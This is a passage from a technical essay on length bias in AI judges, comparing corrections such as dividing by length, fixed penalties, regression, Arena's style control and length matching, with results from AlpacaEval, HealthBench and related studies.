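The desirability test compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers of similar entropy that it was told to make biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of trivial digressions. All of these won far less than half of their comparisons, while answers written to be especially relevant or logical won more than half. Pasting the same answer three times also brought the win rate below 50%, despite the added length. In the information test, answers requested as concise won 16% of comparisons and those requested as detailed won 66%.

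GPT-4 therefore favored added information and penalized crude padding. It may still favor subtler padding, such as the expanded answers that three of Soumik's five judges preferred. Llama 3 8B, a small judge, rated the pasted copies much more favorably than GPT-4 did.

The two parts are harder to separate than the formula suggests. The prompt for detailed answers asked for all relevant aspects, so it may have improved relevance as well as quantity. Entropy also counts irrelevant information, so desirability has to account for relevance. Hu and colleagues' data suggest that desirability isn't independent of length either. They had GPT-4 answer every question within each of five length limits and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

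| Length limit (words) | Average length | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The longest answers contain the most information but win less often than the next-longest ones. Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that very long answers lose desirability, for example by being less consistent. That seems plausible, but it would mean that length affects both parts of the formula, desirability and information.

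### Comparing answers of similar length

The answers in the table also serve as the references in AdapAlpaca, the length-matched comparison that Hu and colleagues propose. Each answer is compared with a reference from the same length interval, so a 500-word answer is compared with the one from 400–600 words. To check the method, 25 people who worked in technology and knew language models well compared the same answers. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three prompts, the last of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The "corrected" column shows the results of applying Dubois and colleagues' statistical correction to the judge's ordinary verdicts.

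| Prompt | People, ordinary | Judge, ordinary | Judge, corrected | People, matched | Judge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| All three qualities | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The judge's win rates are 3 to 5 points above the human ones with ordinary references, but within about a point of them with matched references. People evidently care about length too, or about what comes with it, because concise answers did nearly three times as well with human raters when the references were also short.

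Hu and colleagues argue that the statistical correction fails because it gives concise answers 35.2% when people gave them 10.8%. But the human figure is a total effect and the correction estimates a direct effect, so the correction should be compared with the human figure at matched length, 29.6%. That comparison reduces the error for concise answers from 24 points to 6, and the other two errors from 7 to 2 and from 17 to 10. The correction still does worse than AdapAlpaca, but not nearly as badly as they suggest.

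They also used AdapAlpaca to compare versions of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, with and without DPO, the method that Maiya and colleagues used for character training. DPO lengthened the smallest model's answers from 204 words to 283 and raised its win rate by 4.7 points with ordinary references and 3.2 with length-matched ones. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Depending on the model, between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained with matched references. That estimate is rough because the win rates before DPO differed between the two kinds of reference. In relative terms, the smallest model's win rate rose by a factor of 2.3 with ordinary references but only 1.5 with matched ones, which makes length look more important.

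The intervals are also wide. A 210-word answer and a 390-word answer count as matched, and the references in that interval average 355 words, well above the trained model's 283. More fundamentally, longer references contain more information, so a model that learns to elaborate is compared with stronger answers. AdapAlpaca therefore measures whether a model writes better answers than GPT-4 at a similar length, and gives little credit for learning to add worthwhile content.

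### More informative but wrong

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that apparent length bias is mostly a fair response to substance, even if judges reward information. The study examined AI judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one case, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the park's name.

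To measure this informativeness bias, they split the pairs by whether people preferred the more or less informative answer. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 points. Difficulty alone can't explain the 26.3%, since guessing would give about 50%.

Zou and colleagues then kept only pairs of nearly equal length. On two benchmarks, the gap changed as follows.

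| Judge | First benchmark, before and after | Second benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Matching for length therefore leaves most of the bias in place, because one answer can contain more information than another of the same length without having more substance. In the novel example, a reply might include the claim that most people who leave their jobs to write regret it within a year. If the model made this up, the sentence adds information and looks like a further consideration, but it makes the advice worse.

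The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare them with the corrected version. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8% overall, and its preference for longer answers fell. A judge scoring character could check an invented statistic in a similar way, but it has nothing like the image to check whether a true consideration deserved the weight the answer gave it.

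## What do statistical length corrections do to a score?

A length correction adjusts scores that a judge has already given. It takes less work than other ways of dealing with length because it needs no new answers or judging. But every correction relies on an assumption about how a score should change with length, and different assumptions can give very different results for the same data.

In the hypothetical example, the reflectiveness score rose from 5.0 to 7.0 while the answers grew from 200 to 400 words, and 1.2 points of the 2.0-point gain were deserved. A developer wouldn't know the 1.2 figure. Four common corrections might give these estimates instead.

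| Correction | Calculation | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length | 7.0 × 200/400 − 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.006 points per word | 2.0 − 0.006 × 200 | 0.8 |
| Regression that finds 0.003 points per word | 2.0 − 0.003 × 200 | 1.4 |
| Comparing only answers of about 300 words | Depends on how the base model fills 300 words | 0.4 to 0.8 |

### Dividing by length

The simplest correction scales each score by the ratio of a reference length to the answer's length:

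corrected score = score × (reference length / answer length)

With a reference length of 200 words, the correction leaves the base model's score at 5.0 and lowers the trained model's from 7.0 to 3.5, so a gain of 2.0 points becomes a loss of 1.5. With 400-word responses, the trained model would need a perfect 10 before correction to match the base model's score.

Dividing a score by answer length assumes that the two are proportional, so that an answer twice as long should score twice as high without being any better. Judged scores rise much more slowly than that, which is why the corrected ranking in *MoReBench* mostly followed answer length.

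The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the judge's scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same answers would score 4.0 and 6.0. Division would turn the 6.0 into 3.0, which is 1.0 below the other answer's score instead of 1.5.

Dividing a score by response length is also easy to exploit. The ten-word response "It depends on what you and your friend value most" deserves a 1 for reflectiveness, the lowest possible score, but scaling that score to 200 words raises it to 20 on a 10-point scale.

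Dubois and colleagues tried several gentler corrections on AlpacaEval, and these worked better. The best one divided the win rate by an S-shaped function of the average length difference, and it did nearly as well as their regression method on most tests. The harsher correction's main fault therefore seems to be that it assumes strict proportionality.

### A fixed penalty

The next correction subtracts a constant amount, *c*, for each word above a reference length and adds the same amount for each word below it:

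corrected score = score − *c* × (answer length − reference length)

The reference length cancels out when we compare two models, so only *c* affects the gain. At 0.006 points per word, the trained model loses 1.2 points for its extra 200 words, which leaves a gain of 0.8.

The corrected gain depends on which answers the developer uses to estimate *c*. The padded base answers, which scored 5.8 at 400 words, give a *c* of 0.004 and a corrected gain of 1.2, the right answer. The elaborated ones, which scored 6.6, give a *c* of 0.008 and a corrected gain of only 0.4. We would find a *c* of 0.006 if the added text were about half padding and half elaboration.

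OpenAI uses a fixed penalty for HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, and for HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks based on clinicians' conversations. In both, a judge marks answers against criteria written by physicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula for HealthBench Professional is:

corrected score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

The length correction is 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI set this rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores changed with length. A model set to write more usually adds some useful content as well as padding, so the rate reflects both.

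For other versions of the test, the same procedure gave rates of 2.99 points per 500 characters on the main HealthBench, 3.92 on a subset of hard conversations, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Models already score about 95 on Consensus, so they have little to gain by writing more. Because the rate varies almost twentyfold within one family of medical tests, a developer can't reuse one of these rates to correct reflectiveness scores. The developer has to estimate the rate using the same judge, rubric and kind of question as the scores being corrected.

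The correction can leave most of a model's gain intact when that gain is large relative to its growth in length. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment, against 33.8 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and its answers were 490 characters longer on average. The adjustment reduced its lead from 6.9 points to 5.5. The penalty per extra character would have to be nearly five times as large to eliminate the lead.

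Adjusting for length changes which model ranks higher in some comparisons. In results from November 2026, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and neither model using extended reasoning, the adjustment reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Readers can also use the difference between a model's raw and adjusted scores to tell roughly how long its answers were.

| Test and model | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Implied average length (characters) |
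|---|---|---|---|
| Professional: Claude Opus 5 | 67.94 | 57.76 | 5,460 |
| Professional: GPT-5.6-sol | 62.36 | 59.08 | 3,120 |
| Hard: Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,810 |
| Hard: GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,670 |

On HealthBench Professional, a penalty about a fifth smaller would have left the two models tied. That margin is small, given that OpenAI estimated the penalty rate from its own models. The formula penalises Claude too heavily if Claude's additional text contains more substance than the text OpenAI's models add when set to write more, and too lightly if it contains less.

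### How much the penalty rate varies

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many points out of 100 each of two models gained per additional 1,000 characters. They asked each model to interpret medical cases concisely, in its default manner, or in detail, and fitted a straight line to its average scores and lengths. The table shows the rate for each model.

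| Model | Cases with a stated question | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 | 5.7 |

On the cases with a stated question, DeepSeek's rate is almost twice Qwen's, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly (5.6 to 10.4 for DeepSeek and 2.4 to 6.0 for Qwen). Zhao and colleagues averaged all four figures into a single rate of 5.75 and applied it to ten models.

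The ranking on laboratory reports stayed the same. On the other cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 44.2 to 45.6. The two models would have swapped places even at Qwen's lower rate. Zhao and colleagues note that their rate mixes the effects of length and content, and they describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that doesn't remove the influence of length. That seems the right way to treat any correction that uses a borrowed rate.

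### Raising a score by trimming

When a benchmark's length penalty is public, developers can adjust the length of their systems' answers to suit it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical system of several cooperating AI agents whose answers on HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters. The researchers told the agents that write and check the final answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but never clinical content such as doses and warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.66 to 62.72.

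The trimmed answers don't seem to have kept all the content, despite the instructions. Under the formula, cutting 1,594 characters reduces the length penalty by about 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1. If both published scores include the adjustment, the score before adjustment must have fallen by about 3.6 points. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the trimmed answers lower, at 65.85 compared with 67.71. (A footnote reverses these figures, but the paper's main table and text show a fall.) The 1.1-point rise is also smaller than the standard error of about 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report.

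Whether this is an improvement depends on the reader. A clinician might well prefer an answer that is a third shorter and meets slightly fewer criteria, but the higher score doesn't mean that the system's medical reasoning improved. Similarly, a developer could raise a length-corrected reflectiveness score by removing every doubt that adds less to the score than its length subtracts.

A fixed penalty can also reward a blank reply. On the hard subset of HealthBench, a blank reply is 2,000 characters below the reference length, so it would gain 15.7 points if OpenAI applied the formula without a minimum length. For comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score on that subset is 20.2. A sensible correction would limit the bonus for short answers or give none to answers that meet no criteria.

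### Regression

A regression estimates the effect of length from the scores being corrected, so the developer doesn't have to choose a rate in advance. For trait scores, the simplest version is:

score = *a* + *b* × trained + *c* × words + error

Here "trained" is 1 for the trained model's answers and 0 for the base model's. The regression estimates *c* from how scores vary with length among answers by the same model, and *b* is the gain that remains at equal length. If *c* is 0.003, then *b* is 2.0 − 0.003 × 200 = 1.4.

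That is slightly more than the deserved 1.2, and the error could easily go the other way. Models tend to write less when a question needs less, so their short answers may lose little by being short, which would make *c* too small. But if hard dilemmas draw answers that are both longer and better, *c* is too large unless the regression also accounts for the question.

Dubois and colleagues use a similar method for win rates on AlpacaEval. They model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the reference answer as:

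win probability = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. The first term, *θ*, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. In the second term, *d* is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the reference answer, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh is nearly a straight line for small differences and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so once the difference is large, increasing it further hardly matters. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the reference model.

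To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues first fit the equation to the judge's verdicts. They then set *d* to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose our trained model beats the base model in 80% of comparisons, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the length term doubled the odds, removing it leaves odds of 2 to 1, or a win rate of 67% (ignoring the differences between instructions). Unlike a win rate divided by length, the result is still an ordinary win rate, since it stays between 0 and 100% and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%.

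To see how easily developers could manipulate the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for three of the models.

| Model | Ordinary: concise, standard, detailed | Corrected: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
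| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

With the correction, asking a model for detail raises its score much less. Across the tested models, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from about 25% of the average win rate to 10%. This is good evidence that the corrected score is harder to game, but not that it is accurate. Asking for concise answers may remove useful content, in which case an accurate score should fall. Claude 2.1's remaining 12-point difference could be leftover length bias or a fair penalty for what the concise answers omitted.

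The other main test was agreement with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Over 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The models also differed widely in ability, so the result is little evidence of whether the correction works for two versions of one model, which is the comparison that matters for character training.

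The length correction changed some models' scores substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against 2,049 for the reference model, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

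### Fooling a regression

Regression has a weakness too, since it can inflate the score of a model whose answers are mostly useless. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

In these data, very short answers nearly always lose and normal-length answers nearly always win. The regression attributes this difference to length, so it predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were of normal length. But the attackers chose which answers to shorten, so the quality of those answers can't be inferred from the ones left at normal length.

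Dubois and colleagues reduced the problem with regularization, which discourages large coefficients, including *φ*. The regression then attributed a model's results to length only where the model's general quality did not explain them. This had little effect on models that had not been manipulated. It lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

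Nobody training a model for character is likely to truncate its answers like this, but the same error can arise by accident. If a model gives one-line refusals to the questions it handles worst, a regression may attribute the refusals' low scores to their short length and so raise the model's corrected score.

### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later adopted a similar correction, *style control*, for its own human votes. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that uses the same method. The rankings that Dubois and colleagues used as their standard were not yet adjusted for length, which slightly complicates the test above.

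Arena's ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, *β*, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds the differences in style:

probability that A beats B = logistic(*β*A − *β*B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄)

The four *z* values compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The *γ* values measure how strongly each feature affects votes. Arena estimates them together with the strengths, then ranks models by *β* alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the method to an automatic benchmark and found that length mattered more than any of the formatting features. It measured length as a relative difference:

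length feature = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 400 and 200 words get a value of 0.33, and so do answers of 800 and 400 words.

Including formatting in the correction is useful because, as Soumik's tests suggested, a preference for headings and lists can look like a preference for length. The correction still covers only measured features, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) shows in its analysis of the French comparison site Compar:IA. The regression has no variable for a reflective tone, for example.

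*What Wins a Vote?* also gives the usual formula for turning strengths into ratings:

rating = 1,000 + 400 × *β* / ln(10)

A gap of 400 rating points means tenfold odds of winning for the higher-rated model. In 2024, Arena's published coefficient for length was 0.249, on a standardised scale. One standard deviation of extra relative length therefore added about 43 points, which gives a model a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. *RSI Arena* estimated the coefficient from two sets of its own votes and got 0.169 and 0.394, equivalent to 29 and 68 points. The first estimate's confidence interval includes zero, so the size of the length effect is uncertain even with one method and one kind of voter.

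For some tasks the correction changes very little. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models by the code suggestions that programmers accept, controlled for the length of suggestions and the time they took to arrive, and the broad tiers of the ranking stayed almost the same. Programmers can probably see whether a suggestion does what they need, so length is less likely to sway them than to sway someone judging reflectiveness.

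### Matching by length

With matching, the developer compares only answers of about equal length and discards the rest, which avoids assuming a formula for how length affects scores. AdapAlpaca does this loosely, with reference answers written to fit wide length intervals.

Finding enough matches is difficult. Suppose the base model's answers average 200 words and the trained model's 400, each with a standard deviation of 50 words and a roughly normal distribution. If the two lengths vary independently, only about 6 questions in 1,000 will have answers within 25 words of each other. If both standard deviations are 100 words, about 52 in 1,000 will.

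Those few questions are also unusual, because on most of them the base model wrote far more than it normally does and the trained model far less, so both answers tend to be around 300 words. In our example, the trained model would score about 6.2 at that length. The base model would score 5.4 if its extra 100 words were padding and 5.8 if they were good elaboration, so the matched gain would be 0.8 or 0.4. Neither figure measures how the models compare at their usual lengths, or on the hundreds of questions without a match.

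Another form of matching splits the questions into those where the tested model's answer is longer than the reference answer and those where it is shorter, then gives both groups equal weight. Dubois and colleagues call this the length-balanced win rate. It works acceptably if both groups are large, but if the model's answer is longer on 780 of 805 questions, the other 25 determine half of its score.

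This makes the method extremely vulnerable to truncation. If a developer leaves 10 winning answers longer than the reference and cuts the other 795 to a few characters, the model wins 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, for a balanced win rate of 50%. In the actual test, truncation raised the length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression.

When the lengths don't overlap, a regression still produces a number, but only by extrapolating. If every trained answer is about 200 words longer than the base answer, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate from small variations around that 200-word gap. In the AlpacaEval equation, the tanh term may then be close to 1 for every question, so the fit can't distinguish a length effect from a general advantage. Regularization favours the general advantage, and the corrected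 win rate will be close to the original one. A developer might conclude that length didn't matter, when the data couldn't have shown whether it did.

Before correcting the scores, the developer can plot both models' answer lengths. If the lengths barely overlap, the developer needs new answers at other lengths.

### Slopes within and between models

Each of these corrections except matching needs a slope, meaning the change in score per unit of length. The slope depends on which answers we compare.

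Within a single model, longer answers usually score higher. GPT-4's uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give detail. Between models, longer answers can score no better, or worse. On the same benchmark, the weak open model Guanaco 13B averaged 1,774 characters per answer and won 3.5% of its comparisons, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and won 15.8%.

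*PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), shows how loosely length and score can be related across models. Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast got similar scores on the financial questions, but Kimi's answers were much shorter than the others'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-120b were among the three models with the longest answers, nearly twice as long as those of the top scorers. A line fitted to such averages may be almost flat, even if each model would score higher by writing more.

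Between-model slopes mix the effect of length with differences in ability. Suppose three models average 200, 300 and 400 words and score 7, 6 and 5, because the better models happen to be more concise. Within each model, an extra 100 words adds 0.4 points. The between-model slope is −0.01 points per word, so a correction based on it would add 2.0 points to our trained model's score for being 200 words longer, doubling its gain from 2.0 to 4.0. A correction based on the within-model slope would reduce the gain to 1.2. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by setting the penalty to zero if the estimated slope is negative.

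For a comparison before and after training, a within-model slope is clearly better, but the two versions of the model may have different slopes. In our example, the base model gains 0.004 points per word if it pads. The trained model, which has learned to use the extra length, loses 0.008 points for each word it cuts to shorten its answers to 200 words. The corrected gain is 1.2 with the base model's slope and 0.4 with the trained model's. Applying a single penalty to both versions hides this difference in slopes, which may be part of what the training achieved.

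### Words, characters and logarithms

The result can also depend on whether length is measured in words or characters. If character training teaches a model to use longer words, such as "considerations" and "uncertainty", its answers will grow more in characters than in words. Suppose the average word, including the following space, lengthens from 5.5 characters to 6. The base model's 200 words are then 1,100 characters and the trained model's 400 words are 2,400, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 2. Dividing the 7.0 by length would give 3.2 instead of 3.5.

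Most answers also contain formatting symbols that add to the character count but that readers never see, so Akyürek and colleagues count only letters and digits. A rate from one language can't be used in another, because a Chinese character carries much more meaning than an English letter. The penalty in Zhao and colleagues' study, 5.75 points per 1,000 characters of Chinese, therefore isn't necessarily about twice as strict as the 2.94 points in HealthBench Professional.

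The choice between a straight line and a logarithm makes a larger difference. Suppose a developer finds that going from 100 to 200 words raises the base model's score by 0.6 points. That measurement is consistent with either one. If each additional word has the same effect, the rate is 0.006 points per word, so going from 200 to 400 words adds 1.2 points and the corrected gain is 0.8. If each doubling has the same effect, as a logarithmic scale assumes, going from 200 to 400 words adds only 0.6 points and the corrected gain is 1.4.

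In existing data, a curve fits the relationship between length and score better than a straight line. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write to different length limits, its win rate rose by about 13 points per 100 words between 146 and 355 words, but by only 5 points per 100 words between 541 and 708, after which it fell. A penalty estimated from short answers would therefore be too severe for long ones. To find which curve fits a reflectiveness judge's scores, a developer would need to score answers to the same questions at three or more lengths, since a straight line and a logarithm fit two points equally well.

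## What happens when length is changed on purpose?

Scoring answers to the same questions at deliberately varied lengths gives better evidence of how length affects scores than correcting the scores afterwards. A correction has to use whatever lengths the models happened to produce, and those lengths vary with other things. For example, hard dilemmas draw longer answers, and a model may write less on the questions it handles worst. If a developer adds 200 words to an answer and has the judge score both versions, the question, the model and the original content stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in score.

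Making an answer longer or shorter always changes something else about it, such as its content or style, and that change can also affect the score. The developer can conclude little from the result until they know what else changed.

### Cutting answers short

The easiest way to change length is to cut the end of an answer, which a program can do without understanding the text. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, deletes a chosen fraction of the sentences from the end to test whether a judge detects missing information. Truncation suits that purpose well, but it is a poor test of length bias because an answer that has lost content deserves a lower score.

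How much a reply loses when it is cut short depends on the order of its points. The first two sentences of the 72-word reply about the friend's novel give the advice and the value behind it in 19 words. The doubt about the questioner's taste and the exception for a friend with savings come later. Cutting the reply after two sentences would leave most of its value-grounding and remove nearly all of its reflectiveness. A developer who tested both traits this way might conclude that length biases reflectiveness scores more than value-grounding scores. In fact, reflectiveness would drop more because people and models often state their doubts after their conclusions.

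*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting all answers to a fixed length before judging to remedy length bias. That would stop a model from gaining by writing more, but it would penalise models that state their uncertainty at the end. The judge would also be scoring text no user sees, since a model asked for 200 words would organise its answer differently from the first 200 words of a 400-word one.

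### Adding filler

Padding makes an answer longer while keeping its original content. *BabelJudge* pads an answer by repeating sentences at the end, which makes it strictly worse, so any preference for the padded version is an error. But repetition is easy to spot. GPT-4 marked down answers that Hu and colleagues had pasted three times, and a judge that passes such a test may still reward subtler filler. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instead has a language model add on-topic but redundant sentences without changing the style. The result is closer to what a wordy model writes, if the model adding the filler follows its instructions.

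Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a large test of this kind as part of CALM, their framework for measuring 12 biases in AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, then lengthened the worse answer without adding content. Each judge compared both the original pair and the pair with the lengthened answer. The robustness rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stayed the same. Because judges are slightly inconsistent even when nothing changes, Ye and colleagues also had them repeat the original comparison.

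| Judge | Same verdict when repeated | Same verdict after padding | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9% | 95.2% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 91.5% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 99.8% | 90.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4% | 88.4% | 11.0 |

These effects are fairly small, but the test made it hard for padding to change a verdict, because one answer in each pair was meant to be clearly better. If a judge puts the better answer ahead by 2 points, a half-point bonus for padding doesn't change the verdict, though it would reverse a lead of 0.3 points. Ye and colleagues found larger biases on a second set of questions, taken from preference data, and suggest that smaller differences in quality were the reason. But they didn't test verbosity on that set, only other biases, so the comparison only weakly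 supports the explanation.

The robustness rate also doesn't show whether padding helps or hurts an answer, because a changed verdict counts the same either way. If a judge already prefers the better answer, marking the other one down for padding doesn't change the verdict. When Ye and colleagues lengthened the answers further, some judges favored the very long ones less, while others favored them more.

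Five people checked the lengthened answers, and a majority found some unintended bias in 7.2% of them. In one example from the paper, a plain vector calculation becomes chatty as well as longer, with phrases like "ya know?", and a judge could reasonably mark it down for tone.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows the direction of length bias more clearly by testing reward models on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, where the correct one is either concise or verbose. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. All the reward models it tested showed a significant length effect, but an older one favoured verbose answers while several newer ones penalised them. A developer could adapt this test to character by pairing a reflective answer with an unreflective one and padding each in turn.

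### Rewriting with the same content

A full rewrite could in principle produce two natural answers with the same content but different lengths. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of influences on models' decisions that the models don't mention, tried something like this with résumés. A language model lengthened each résumé by adding three bullet points to every job, or shortened it by reducing each job description to one sentence. The researchers compared 40 pairs line by line. Many of the lines that differed were specific achievements with numbers, which an employer has good reason to value. Even when the model changed only the wordiness of individual sentences, the amount of information changed too, so the study's quality check rejected these tests.

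Reflective writing may be harder still to rewrite at a different length. The short reply about the novel includes the sentence "I'm assuming your taste is a fair guide to her chances, and it may not be if you dislike the genre." Shortening this to "if your taste is a fair guide" keeps the assumption but loses the reason to doubt it. A developer could have readers list the considerations in each version, without telling them which is the original, and keep only the pairs whose lists match. Those pairs would test the effect of length more cleanly, but their answers would probably be simpler than usual.

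### Asking the model for a different length

The developer can ask the model to write a new answer instead of editing an existing one. This produces complete, natural answers but gives the developer the least control over content, because the model determines what gets left out.

Zhao and colleagues used this design to estimate the length penalty for their medical benchmark. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 406 cases with a concise, a default and a detailed instruction. Even the concise instruction called for a complete interpretation. The median answer grew from about 510 characters with the concise instruction to about 1,900 with the detailed one for DeepSeek, and from about 820 to about 2,520 for Qwen.

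Scores rose with length for both models, by 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters. Zhao and colleagues later averaged these rates into a single penalty. At those rates, switching from the concise to the detailed instruction would add roughly 7 to 11 points out of 100. In the main results, only 7.5 points separated second place from fifth on the cases with a stated question, so changing one sentence in the prompt could move a model several places.

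The adjusted rankings were still close to the original ones. On laboratory reports, the order didn't change, though the score of the first-place medical system, OpenEvidence, fell from 44.7 to 42.4. On the cases with a stated question, the rankings before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.93. The main changes there were that Kimi-K3 took second place and GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers averaged 749 characters, overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro for fifth.

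Zhao and colleagues caution about mixing length with content, which is almost unavoidable with these instructions because a request for a detailed interpretation is a request for more content. A good part of the rise is probably elaboration, since the judge also marked the answers against criteria written by physicians, which padding shouldn't meet. The scoring rule tends to lower the scores of longer answers, because they have more room for a safety-critical error and one such error reduces the score to zero, so the slope is the net result of both effects.

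### Missing the target

Models also often miss the target when asked for an exact length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of exactly 16 to 8,192 words. The best model, o3-mini, missed by 13% on average. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by about 30%, and Llama 3.1 8B by 70%. Only three of the 26 models averaged 60 or more on the study's 100-point scale, where a text that is 10% too short or 26% too long scores about 60. The very long targets account for some of these failures. Models did much better when given only a maximum length, but a 400-word limit also permits a 150-word answer.

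Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested targets of 100 to 400 words, which is closer to the length of ordinary advice. They found that models are bad at estimating how much they have written, and get worse as the text grows. To correct this, they interrupt the model after each sentence and insert a running count. The table shows how far texts missed the target on average, and the share that came within 10 words of it, without and with this count.

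| Model and task | Average miss (words) | Within 10 words | Average miss with count | Within 10 words with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, summaries | 61 | 6% | 21 | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 55 | 9% | 9 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 33 | 14% | 16 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 52 | 10% | 22 | 45% |

The count hardly changed the judged quality of these texts. But on general questions, the models sometimes wrote towards the target and gave worse answers as a result. A developer who enforces a length too strictly may therefore create the padding that the experiment was supposed to hold constant. These are small models, and the best ones of late 2026 may well do better, but a developer should still measure the length of the responses instead of relying on the request.

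In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled length from the start when comparing human and machine summaries. They kept only the human summaries of 95 to 105 words, which left 562 of 4,000 articles. For the machine summaries, they relied on instructing the models to write around 100 words. The AI judges still rarely chose the human summary, so similar length evidently didn't remove their other preferences.

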